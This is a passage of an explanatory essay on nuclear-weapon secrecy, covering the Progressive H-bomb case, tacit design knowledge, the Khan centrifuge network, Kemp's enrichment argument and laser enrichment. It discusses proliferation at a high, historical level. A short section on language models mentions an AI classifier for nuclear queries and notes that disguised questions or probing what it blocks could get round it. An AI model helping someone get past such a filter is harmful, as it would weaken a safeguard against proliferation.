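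The department also classified Hansen's letter and obtained an order barring the *Daily Californian* from printing it. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September. The *Chicago Tribune*, a mainstream newspaper, had already told the government that it planned to publish parts of the letter and challenged officials to stop it.

The government then dropped the case, saying that Hansen's letter had made the secret public. The appeals court cancelled the injunction, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November 1979 exactly as he had written it. DeVolpi and colleagues think the letter gave the government a convenient way to withdraw while keeping the born secret doctrine intact. Wellerstein likewise believes the government withdrew because it might have lost. The Justice Department spent another year investigating possible leaks, with the Argonne physicists among the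 apparent suspects, and announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone.

When Morland explained the great secret at a press conference, the journalists listened with what he called "polite uninterest".

### Secrets compiled from public facts

Some of the government's trouble came from avoidable mistakes, such as declassifying the report. But a more careful department would have faced a similar problem because of the kind of secret it was trying to protect.

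Warren found that public sources already suggested "a number of possible designs" for a thermonuclear weapon, but a foreign scientist who read them all would not have known which one was right. Suppose there were ten designs that looked equally plausible. Morland had little training in physics, so his article describing one of them might have led a careful scientist to raise its chance of being correct from 10% to 15%. When the US government went to court to suppress the article, with a supporting affidavit from Hans Bethe, that chance would have risen to nearly 100%. These figures are invented, but they show why DeVolpi and colleagues thought the article had essentially no value to another country until officials confirmed it.

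Each further act of classification also gave information away. An official who declares a letter secret tells everyone with a copy that something in it is right. If the letter lists published books, readers also learn where to look. Postol had warned the government that references in his unclassified affidavit might lead readers to classified concepts in college textbooks, but the government ignored him. In an editors' note printed with the article, The Progressive admitted that Morland had made technical errors, and added that the attempt to suppress the article had disclosed "far more technical information" than he had.

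The lawsuit also gave people a reason to search. Hansen wrote to Percy partly because the case worried him. Before March 1979, the hydrogen bomb was one of many subjects covered by a magazine that few Americans read, and by September newspapers across the country were writing about it.

The obvious alternative was to say nothing. The Energy Department's present rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), include a "no comment" policy. Silence would have avoided confirming anything in the article, but it would also have allowed publication, and officials in 1979 believed the article was dangerous. They could stop it only by explaining why it was dangerous, and the law seemed to require them to try to stop it.

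Lawyers call the idea behind the government's argument the mosaic theory. Harmless pieces of information may reveal something important when combined, so the whole can be secret even if none of the pieces is. One contributor to *Roundtable Review 15-11*, a set of essays on Wellerstein's book (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), cites the legal scholar David Pozen's objection that such a claim is "unfalsifiable". A defendant cannot rebut the claim by showing that every piece was public, and only the government knows what the pieces are supposed to reveal together.

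The theory has some merit, because putting public facts together takes work. The Livermore designers spent about three person-years on it, and a finished compilation can save the next person that effort, as Warren said. But it can't save much more than the effort of doing the work again. Morland needed six months or two years (accounts differ), and Hansen produced his own version as a hobby. For a country about to spend billions of dollars on a thermonuclear programme, one writer's salary for two years is a trivial saving. Morland and Hansen could not check their answers, so a government would still have to do that by calculation and testing. The article could not save it that expense, although official confirmation might have saved it some.

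### Did the article help anyone build a bomb?

The Secretaries of State and Defense told Warren that publication would increase the spread of thermonuclear weapons. More than 45 years later, no country is publicly known to have used Morland's article in a weapon programme.

Wellerstein found that no new country developed thermonuclear weapons during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. India claimed to have tested one in 1998, nineteen years after the article appeared, and North Korea made the same claim in 2017. Both had already tested fission weapons and had spent decades building the industry needed to make them. Even if their scientists had read the article, it would be hard to argue that it led quickly to a thermonuclear weapon.

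This record is strong evidence against Warren's finding that damage was certain and direct. It is much weaker evidence against his more modest claim that the article might save somebody time. Weapon programmes do not disclose which public sources they used, and a country that avoided six months of mistakes in the 1980s would have had no reason to say so. Even a programme that gained from public sources might not have gained from Morland, because Hansen's letter and the government's own disclosures had also come out, and the United States officially released more information about its weapons in the 1990s (see "What happened as nuclear knowledge spread").

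It is also unclear how many countries could have used the help, since in 1979 only a few outside the original five had a fission bomb or enough fissile material for one. DeVolpi and colleagues add that most small countries would have no military use for a hydrogen bomb, since a fission bomb is already destructive enough. Wellerstein's main lesson is that a government that knew the secret still needed materials, experienced people and a large nuclear industry, so information was not the obstacle.

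The case is a less direct test of secrecy about fission weapons, because a good design might help a group with stolen material much more than Morland's article could have helped India.

### What the case left undecided

Because the government withdrew, no higher court ruled on whether Congress can make a private citizen's ideas secret at birth. Warren, the trial judge, had applied the Act to Morland's article, but only in a preliminary order, which the appeal court cancelled without settling the question. According to MTSU's encyclopedia, his opinion still serves as a precedent. Other judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. Anthony Lewis, a columnist for the *New York Times*, worried at the time that the six months of censorship would become a precedent for later governments.

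As far as the available accounts show, the government has not sued a private publisher under the Act since the *Progressive* case. Quist describes *The Progressive* as the only private party the government has taken to court for refusing to comply. The March 2026 version of Wikipedia's article *Restricted Data* likewise lists one test of prior restraint, with inconclusive results. Wikipedia is weak evidence for the years since Quist wrote, but a second case would probably have attracted a lot of attention.

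At least one opportunity came in 2015, when the physicist Kenneth Ford, who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb as a young man, published a memoir, *Building the H Bomb*. The National Security Archive lists a *New York Times* report that the book had run "afoul" of the Energy Department. According to a review on the History News Network, the department still had legal authority over the information in the book but had not used it. An official who remembered the *Progressive* case could reasonably have decided that a lawsuit would sell more copies and show readers which pages to study.

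One of the essays on Wellerstein's book suggests a further reason for caution. Officials have often known that their secrecy system might not survive a determined challenge in court, but people can still comply with a law that hasn't been tested. *Scientific American* and the centrifuge companies gave way without a lawsuit. If the government lost a case on the born secret doctrine, the next magazine might refuse to comply.

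The doctrine remains in force, with some limits on how officials use it. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the department's classification office decides its status. If a private person produced the information without a government contract, only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify it, and they must do so in writing. The Code of Federal Regulations then requires a public notice, which need not reveal any details. This fits oddly with a law that supposedly made the information secret all along. Quist makes a similar objection to an earlier version of the rules, which also seemed to let officials decide something the Act had already decided.

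A Secretary first used this power over private information on 26 June 2001. The information concerned SILEX, a process that separates isotopes with lasers and could be used to enrich uranium.

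## Why a design is not yet a weapon

Livermore let its three physicists assume that someone else could make any part they designed. People building a real bomb have to shape the metal, make the explosives and electronics, and judge whether the result will work. The harder these steps are, the less a leaked design helps, and the less likely it is that anyone who obtains the material can build a weapon.

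### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who study the sociology of technology at the University of Edinburgh, divide bomb-builders' knowledge into two kinds. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols". People can store it, copy it and send it to strangers. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compare it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain.

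Unlike plutonium, a design or a skill stays with its owner when someone else acquires it. But a skill is slower to pass on than a design, because the pupil usually has to work beside the teacher or learn by trial and error. Skill also fades without practice and can die out if nobody trains successors.

The line between the two kinds of knowledge moves over time. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Money can therefore replace some skills, though usually only after others have practised them for years.

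### Could the skill be lost?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, contrary to the common view. If the laboratories stopped designing weapons for perhaps two generations, the people with practised judgement would die without passing it on. Textbook physics would survive, and a later government could still build a bomb, but it would have to relearn much of the craft because the surviving documents would not be enough.

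The first evidence comes from the history of Los Alamos. Before the laboratory opened, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join it, arguing that a bomb would be easy to make once the plants had produced the plutonium. The first staffing plan, which MacKenzie describes in *Knowing Machines*, provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but many of the hardest problems turned out to be in engineering.

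This history shows that knowing nuclear physics was not enough to build a weapon. It is weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit, because the physicists may simply have lacked facts from metallurgy and engineering that other people could have written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this possibility but think the historical record suggests that the missing knowledge was tacit.

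For more direct evidence, they also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapon laboratories, most of them at Los Alamos and Livermore. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but the designers said the programs left out important physics and it took experience to know when to trust them. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25% of it. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good ones. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found he could not.

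Many of the people MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had reasons to stress their own judgement. Some were campaigning against a ban on nuclear tests, which is easier to oppose if only tests can train designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious problem is that most interviewees had worked on compact modern weapons with little margin for error. One source told them that much of the physics of simpler, larger weapons is "quite forgiving".

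During a voluntary pause in American nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, some senior staff left, and those who remained grew more confident in their calculations. When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons, which cast doubt on much of the stockpile. Three years is too short for the skills to disappear, so this is evidence of unchecked confidence more than of lost skill. But it suggests that people may not notice when their judgement is getting worse.

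Ritchie (2023) takes the idea further in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treating a weapon programme as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs. In his view, lasting disarmament would mean dismantling the whole system, which includes letting tacit knowledge erode.

### Countries that started with someone else's design

The third line of evidence is how long other countries took to build a bomb. If written knowledge were enough, a country with a good description of a working bomb should have needed much less time than the Manhattan Project. The dates in the table are from MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology, and some are approximate.

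| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Known help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier bomb to copy |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description from Klaus Fuchs |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Some data left behind by Soviet advisers |

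The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. When Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people for his laboratory, officials wanted to know why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. After the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, some of them compiled a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work", but they ended up repeating much of it. The British also changed the design because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled bomb.

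Even a perfect copy of the American drawings would have lacked information that Soviet engineers needed. Gordin, quoted by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, notes that Soviet epoxies, washers and solder were different from American ones. Soviet engineers therefore had to establish the properties of their own materials precisely, even in the few cases where they had the full American details. Engineers could measure these properties and write them down, so this was not tacit knowledge in the strict sense, but a spy in New Mexico could not have supplied measurements of Soviet materials.

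James Frank made a similar point when he introduced the briefings on the Nth Country Experiment. After the war, he said, many people seemed to believe in a secret that someone could pass to another country on a few pieces of paper. In the introduction, which Dobson and colleagues print, he allowed that stolen blueprints might convey "some basic facts about fission weapons", but he thought most technical people would consider understanding at least as important and much harder to transfer. The designers in the experiment had gained their understanding by working on the problem for years, and Wellerstein still doubted that their bomb would have performed as they expected.

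The timings are weak evidence of how long design takes, because each country in the table also had to produce its fissile material. Nobody knows how long the design work would have taken if the material had been ready at the start. Britain had much better help than the Soviet Union and still took longer, mainly because it had less money for producing material and gave the work a lower priority. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how many months or years a design takes.

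There is also some evidence against them. As far as they could tell, every country that had tested a bomb by the time they wrote had succeeded on its first attempt, which is surprising if the necessary judgement takes a decade to acquire. Livermore's first two test devices, however, failed in 1953, although its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of design, while the foreign teams had mostly been cautious. Judgement seems to matter most when designers depart from what has worked before.

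Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq bought advanced equipment from Western companies, collected the open literature and obtained relevant computer programs. Inspectors later found that it had produced at least five designs but still had not settled on a practical one, and that a shortage of skilled people had hampered the work. Iraq had also failed to produce enough HEU, so nobody knows whether it could have built a bomb if it had the material.

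Dennis concludes that a shortage of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure, but is unlikely to stop it. This seems right for states, but the evidence applies much less to a group that wants one crude bomb and does not have to produce the material.

### How hard is a crude device?

Every well-documented programme since 1945 aimed at an arsenal, and its designers treated the first bomb as a step towards better ones. They had little reason to economise on design, because the material cost so much more. Los Alamos used more than 20,000 explosive castings in 18 months of test firings, a minor expense beside the plutonium, which had cost about $1 billion. Governments spent this much to be nearly certain of success. A group willing to accept a weak or unreliable explosion might manage with far less.

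Theodore Taylor, the former designer whose views had inspired Phillips, argued this most forcefully. He and the lawyer Mason Willrich wrote in *Nuclear Theft* (1974) that a few people, or conceivably one, could design and build a crude bomb using public information if they had the material. But Teller called the idea that someone could secretly develop a nuclear explosive in a garage a myth.

Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious assessment, *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?*, with Carson Mark, who had led theoretical work at Los Alamos, and three other specialists. They still concluded that a terrorist group with fissile material could make a bomb, but it would need members who were "thoroughly informed in several quite distinct areas". A manual could describe the necessary operations, but people without experience of them were unlikely to carry them out smoothly.

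The National Academies' 2024 study is closer to the later assessment and ranks expertise below material as a barrier. According to the study, nuclear weapons, material and expertise are "almost entirely controlled by state actors", so terrorists would need either a state's complicity or a failure of its controls. The National Academies consider terrorists more likely to use a dirty bomb than a nuclear weapon.

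All three studies accept that a non-state group with enough material might build a weapon. They differ over how many people it would need and how experienced those people would have to be. Willrich and Taylor thought that published knowledge could be enough, while Mark and his co-authors thought that the group would need specialists with practical experience. The National Academies thought that specialists and material would both most likely come from a state. This makes the need for specialists less reassuring, because a collapsing government could lose control of both at the same time.

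No experiment can safely settle whether a low-skill route exists, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot rule one out. They add in a newspaper article that South Africa took some short cuts of this kind in its small, secret programme. But South Africa was a state with a nuclear industry, and American intelligence could follow its work in reasonable detail.

The worked example in "The argument for guarding material rather than designs" gave a group with material and a usable design a 20% chance of building a bomb that worked. Suppose that an optimist about Taylor's route would put this at 50% and a sceptic at 2%. With the other numbers unchanged, the overall chance is either

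0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025

or

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0001

The two answers differ by a factor of 25, which reflects how little anyone knows. A government that cannot tell which is right should not rely on thieves being incompetent. If Taylor was right, good guards are even more valuable, because little else would stop a group that gets past them.

### Can language models supply the missing skill?

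Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn mainly from text. They can find, explain and combine explicit knowledge much faster than a person searching a library, which might shorten the work that took the Nth Country designers three person-years. They are less able to supply knowledge that designers never wrote down, or the secret test results that designers use to check their calculations.

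Unlike a textbook, a model can also offer advice when a procedure goes wrong. Users can describe what happened and ask what to try next, as they might ask an experienced colleague. The advice is based only on their description, and people with little practice may not notice the detail that matters. Still, this could replace some trial and error, so models may help with more than facts.

AI developers have begun to restrict the factual help their models give. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations on nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, and reported an accuracy of 96% in preliminary tests. That accuracy is useful because many students and engineers ask innocent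 questions about reactors, but it is little evidence of how the classifier would handle someone who disguised a question.

Anthropic needed the government's help because the law keeps the relevant secrets from private companies. Only people with clearances can say which answers would be dangerous, and they have to give advice without revealing the secrets. The *Progressive* case showed how easily such advice can confirm a secret. A user who learned exactly which questions a filter blocked might learn which ideas officials took seriously. A filter on a company's service also doesn't affect models that people run on their own computers.

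The best evidence about practical skill is from biology, where researchers can safely ask beginners to do real laboratory work. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial with 153 novices. Of the 77 with access to language models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%).

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points higher without models, with a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points either way. The result is therefore consistent with models raising the success rate from 6.6% to nearly 13%, or lowering it almost to zero. But it is evidence against the idea that the models of the time turned most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

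Those models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. The trial's participants were also novices, while a serious weapon programme would recruit trained people. An engineer might gain more from a model than a beginner because she could ask better questions and spot bad answers, or she might gain less because she already knew most of what it could tell her. The trial doesn't show which is more likely. It also involved handling cells, which is a different skill from casting metal.

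Even a perfect adviser would leave a terrorist group without fissile material. In the worked example, suppose that a model gave the group a flawless design and every skill it lacked. The second and third chances would both rise to 1:

0.01 × 1 × 1 = 0.01

This is ten times the original 0.001, a serious increase. But the overall chance cannot exceed the chance of getting the material, however much the model helps with the design. The model could do more damage by helping a state enrich uranium or run a reactor, because that would also raise the chance of getting the material.

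### What design secrecy still buys

Keeping designs secret mostly slows a bomb-builder's design work, and how much that delays the first bomb depends on what else the builder is waiting for. Judge Warren worried that Morland's article would save a country time, but a government can work on its design while it builds its plants. If the plants take eight years and the design takes three, a stolen design that saves all three years may not produce the first bomb any sooner, although it would free some good physicists for other work.

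Delay matters much more when a group has just stolen material, because each week the group spends correcting mistakes gives police and intelligence services another week to find it. A group that had prepared before the theft would need less time, but it would still have to work with a material that few people have ever handled. Publishing a complete, tested design would shorten the delay by an unknown amount.

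Secrecy also restricts what experienced people may teach. This may now be its most useful effect, because a designer who answers questions for a month can pass on knowledge that drawings don't contain. Soviet weapon specialists in China in the late 1950s told their hosts so little that the Chinese remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". But according to Dennis, Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapon scientist to teach a specialised manufacturing skill. Governments can track a few hundred such people more easily than they can track files.

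The idea of the hydrogen bomb has proved difficult to keep secret, and tacit knowledge may matter less in turning a fission bomb into a hydrogen bomb than in building the fission bomb. Three of the four countries that followed the United States made that step faster than it had. MacKenzie and Spinardi also found designers more confident that written knowledge was enough for the fusion stage. If so, a leaked document could help more with a hydrogen bomb than with a first fission bomb, but only a state that already had a working fission bomb could use it.

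Compact, reliable warheads that fit on a missile are harder to develop. Designers predict how they will behave using computer programs corrected against the results of many nuclear tests. Published sources contain no substitute for those results, and a country that ran its own tests would find it hard to hide its weapons programme. By guarding the programs and the test data, governments can still make it much harder for a country with one crude bomb to build a modern arsenal.

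## What happened as nuclear knowledge spread

Learning how to design a weapon does not give people any fissile material, but learning how to make that material, called production knowledge, can. People who know how to build centrifuges can produce more weapon material every month if they can pay for a plant and staff it.

The three chances multiplied in "The argument for guarding material rather than designs" show how much this matters. Imagine a government with some industry but no enrichment plant. Suppose it has a 10% chance of getting material, a 50% chance of having a usable design and a 20% chance of building a weapon that works:

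0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01

A leaked design could at most double this, to 0.02. Leaked centrifuge plans that raised the chance of getting material to 50% would multiply it by five, to 0.05. These numbers are invented, and a terrorist group would gain far less from the plans because it has nowhere to build a plant. But when the concern is governments, as it usually is in non-proliferation policy, leaked production knowledge is more dangerous than a leaked weapon design.

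### The O'Leary declassifications

Hazel O'Leary, the US Secretary of Energy from 1993 to 1997, released more nuclear information than any official since the Smyth Report of 1945, according to Steven Aftergood's *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) in Secrecy News, a newsletter he wrote for the Federation of American Scientists. Aftergood campaigned for openness and was peripherally involved in O'Leary's initiative, so he may overrate it a little.

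O'Leary published a complete list of American nuclear tests with their yields, the size of the country's stocks of HEU and weapon-grade plutonium, and most of the secret research on inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other beams compress tiny pellets of fuel. She held her first press conference on 7 December 1993, the anniversary of Pearl Harbor, and a *Washington Times* columnist compared the damage from the disclosures to that of the Japanese attack.

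Most of what she released described what the United States had, with little on how to make it. A foreign engineer can learn from a list of tests only how many there were and how large they were. The figures on material stocks even help with material control, because outsiders can use them to check a government's accounts. The fusion research was more sensitive, since some of its physics overlaps with that of the hydrogen bomb.

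No country is publicly known to have used the information O'Leary published in a weapon. North Korea is the only country to have acquired its first nuclear weapon since 1993, and it made the plutonium for its 2006 test in its own reactor, which none of her lists could have supplied. Her successors returned to earlier secrecy practices, but they could not take back what she had published.

### The Iraqi documents of 2006

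In 2006 the US government ran a public website of documents captured in Iraq. The Daily Star's *US posted Iraqi nuclear bomb documents on Internet* (2006) reports that IAEA officials complained that autumn about "roughly a dozen" papers from Iraq's pre-1991 nuclear research, which contained diagrams and equations. Experts told the *New York Times* that the papers amounted to a basic guide to building a bomb. The government suspended access after the newspaper asked about the complaints, according to Cornwell's *US shuts down 'how to build a nuclear bomb' website* (2006).

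The officials responsible for controlling this knowledge had reviewed the documents and cleared them for release, so the failure was theirs. It is less clear that the failure was dangerous. In Secrecy News' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* (2006), Aftergood complained that journalists had been discovering the secret of the bomb for decades, in the Smyth Report, the *Progressive* case and elsewhere. He accepted that real weapon secrets remained, but the basics had long been public.

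Iraq's scientists never settled on a practical design, which supports his view. Papers from a failed programme could still help a reader avoid some mistakes, but no weapon is known to have resulted from them.

Aftergood also pointed to a proposal, which the *New York Times* had not reported, to export about 15 kilograms of HEU to Canada. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had published it the week before. The uranium was enriched to 93%, so the shipment would contain about 14 kilograms of uranium-235, more than half a significant quantity. There was no scandal to report, since the export was lawful and Canada is a safe customer. Still, a thief who took that shipment would have been much closer to a bomb than anyone who downloaded the documents.

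### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge plans in the 1970s from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took them home. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough HEU for a weapon, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005). Khan then moved to a faster centrifuge and began exporting surplus parts for the old one through many of the channels he had used to buy parts for Pakistan. Iran, Libya and North Korea obtained centrifuge technology from him, and he made offers to Iraq and possibly others.

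Libya is the best-documented customer, because it renounced its programme in December 2003 and let inspectors in. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes a government with money and plenty of uranium that made very little progress. Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981. A foreign expert then spent about ten years helping its technicians develop a centrifuge, but by Libya's account they never got one to work. Khan offered his technology in January 1984, but a Libyan official thought it required more scientific and industrial capacity than the country had.

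Libya bought information from Khan's network around 1990 and considered it poor value. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. By October 2000 it had successfully tested one machine. It then ordered 10,000 of a more advanced model, and parts began to arrive in bulk in December 2002 from a supply chain that ran through 13 countries. The rotating parts never arrived, and after two decades Libya had enriched no uranium.

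In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also gave Libya documents on designing and manufacturing a nuclear weapon. Libyan scientists told inspectors that they had not seriously studied the drawings and did not know that anything was missing from them. The inspectors found no sign of work on a weapon and concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the components for one. They called Libya's account of its whole programme "not inconsistent" with their findings, a phrase they use when there is too little evidence to confirm what a state has told them.

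The drawings may have spread beyond Libya, and some of Khan's customers may never have been identified. The inspectors were disturbed to find that much of the network's information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form. US and UN officials have said that investigators found blueprints for at least two types of weapon on computers belonging to Swiss associates of Khan, according to Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade*.

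The network's centrifuge plans contributed to weapons in two countries. Pakistan enriched the uranium for its first bombs with machines based on Khan's stolen plans. North Korea tested a plutonium bomb before its centrifuges could have mattered much, but the centrifuges have probably enlarged its arsenal since. Iran has built up a large stock of enriched uranium but has no known weapon. Much of its know-how has probably survived the bombing of its plants.

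### Kemp's argument

Khan's customers paid a lot for centrifuges. But R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could develop the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export rules can control. A secret plant would also be very hard to detect. If he is right, export controls, which are one part of material control, cannot stop a determined state.

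Kemp's main evidence is the history of the centrifuge. The technology needed for a first bomb has stayed the same since the 1960s, while ordinary industry has improved almost everywhere. Kemp studied about 20 national programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", at a level that many or most developing countries could now match. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives a slightly different figure in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, where he writes that 13 of 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help, but both figures are about two-thirds.

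In an early study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, the contractor Union Carbide judged that it would "not be too difficult" to build a small secret centrifuge plant that could supply material for a few weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, the company thought even a relatively underdeveloped country could do it, although it would need foreign help to do it quickly. By the time the United States classified its centrifuge research in 1960, the main ideas had begun to circulate among engineers in several countries.

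According to an article by Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million in 2014.

This changes the cost comparison from the Nth Country Experiment, in which the plutonium plants cost about 400 times as much as the design. American consumer prices rose roughly sevenfold between 1967 and 2014. The $60 million for the plutonium plants would therefore be about $420 million in 2014 money, and the $150,000 for the design about $1 million:

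$20,000,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 20

With Kemp's plant, the material costs only 20 times as much as the design. The comparison is rough, because his plant would make one bomb's worth a year, compared with about six significant quantities for the plutonium plants, and his figure may leave out other costs, such as obtaining and preparing the uranium. If secrecy made the design work take five times as long, it would add $4 million, which is 20% of the cost of Kemp's plant but only 1% of the cost of the plutonium plants. So as material gets cheaper, a government gains relatively more from keeping designs secret as well.

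The centrifuge also can't be banned in practice, because it is the cheapest way to make fuel for power reactors. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, published in Physics Today, describes it as essentially impossible to abandon and particularly well suited to a first weapon.

Kemp would keep export controls but objects to relying on them. He thinks they still make it harder to develop faster centrifuges and other ways of making material, and that they added to the troubles of badly run programmes such as Libya's. But he told MIT News' *3 Questions* that controls half a century old "cannot possibly hold up forever", and that governments should address the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

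### What controls still do

Kemp's critics point to the countries that wanted a bomb. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation abstract, lists Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea as the main countries of concern over two decades, and states that none of them could make centrifuges without help. All four relied on buying abroad. Kemp's examples of countries that developed centrifuges independently include Italy and Sweden, which had strong industries and never built a weapon.

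That is a serious problem for Kemp's argument, but it does not disprove it. A government may buy parts because it cannot make them, or because buying looks quicker. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery suspects that Khan's customers lacked confidence in their own industries and were tempted by a short cut. Libya is harder for Kemp to explain, because its technicians tried for ten years with an expert's help. Kemp blames bad institutions. He may be right, but governments with bad institutions are among the most likely to want a bomb. If they cannot master the technology, it is wrong in practice to say that nearly all states can.

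Montgomery disputes the idea that spreading technology means spreading weapons, arguing in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan's centrifuge plans slowed the programmes that used them. The plans described a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. They were incomplete and inaccurate, and they omitted the reasons for the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped its own simpler machine to follow them. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's design took six years to complete, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took two years on average.

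The plans can't explain all of the four-year difference, since Pakistan also had less industry than most of the countries in the average. But the comparison fits the experience of the Soviet and British teams, who tried to copy the American bomb and ended up redoing much of the work.

Buying abroad also exposes the buyer to detection. Montgomery writes that because Khan's customers all used the same parts, intelligence agencies learned what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. They tracked one cargo from the factory and in 2003 had the ship carrying it, the *BBC China*, intercepted on its way there. Their knowledge of the machines also helped with the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, including by the computer virus Stuxnet. Governments tightened export rules after each discovery.

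The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that inspectors in Libya found a nuclear programme older and more advanced than foreign intelligence agencies had thought.

Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for non-proliferation. This seems too generous, since Pakistan got its bombs and North Korea got a second source of material. His claim that controls made these programmes slower and easier to spot is better supported. But controls expose a programme this way only if the government buys something others can trace, and Kemp is worried about a government that buys almost nothing. Pakistan is the only country whose first weapon used uranium from centrifuges, and it bought parts all over Europe. No country is known to have built its first bomb using a small, secret, home-made plant. Kemp has shown that many countries could probably build such a plant, but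 why none has used one to make a first bomb remains an open question.

Montgomery expects newer technology to follow the same pattern. A 3D printer could make some centrifuge parts from a digital file, which is easier to send than the parts themselves. But operating the printer takes considerable skill, and exporters can control the more specialised machines and materials. Artificial intelligence might help engineers develop parts faster, and language models could explain published information. Artificial intelligence might also help inspectors recognise a likely plant in satellite images. Montgomery found no evidence that 3D printing had yet increased the risk.

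### The secrecy that still covers laser enrichment

Governments have largely lost control of the basic idea of the centrifuge, but they are still trying to protect the next method of enrichment, which uses lasers. A precisely tuned laser can affect uranium-235 while leaving uranium-238 almost untouched, which makes it possible to separate the two. In principle, a laser plant could be smaller than a centrifuge plant of the same capacity and use less power, which would make it attractive both to a fuel company and to a government that wanted to enrich uranium secretly.

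The best-known version of laser enrichment is SILEX, which an Australian company developed privately and the US government declared Restricted Data in 2001. Aftergood calls the government's power to classify private work constitutionally questionable, and in 2021 he knew of no case since SILEX in which the government had used it.

The case for secrecy is stronger for laser enrichment than it was for Morland's article, because another country could use the secret to produce enriched uranium. Few people have practical experience with laser enrichment, and it has yet to replace centrifuges in any known commercial programme, so much of the engineering is not in textbooks. A few more years of secrecy could give inspectors time to work out how to look for laser enrichment plants.

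Secrecy about laser enrichment probably won't last, because other scientists understand lasers too. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its researchers had used them a few years earlier to enrich a tiny amount of uranium, far too little for a weapon, without telling the IAEA. They clearly understood the principle, and each company that tries to commercialize the process will train more people in it. But a laboratory experiment is a long way from a working plant, and secrecy may protect the details that separate the two for some time longer.

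### Fifteen or twenty nuclear powers

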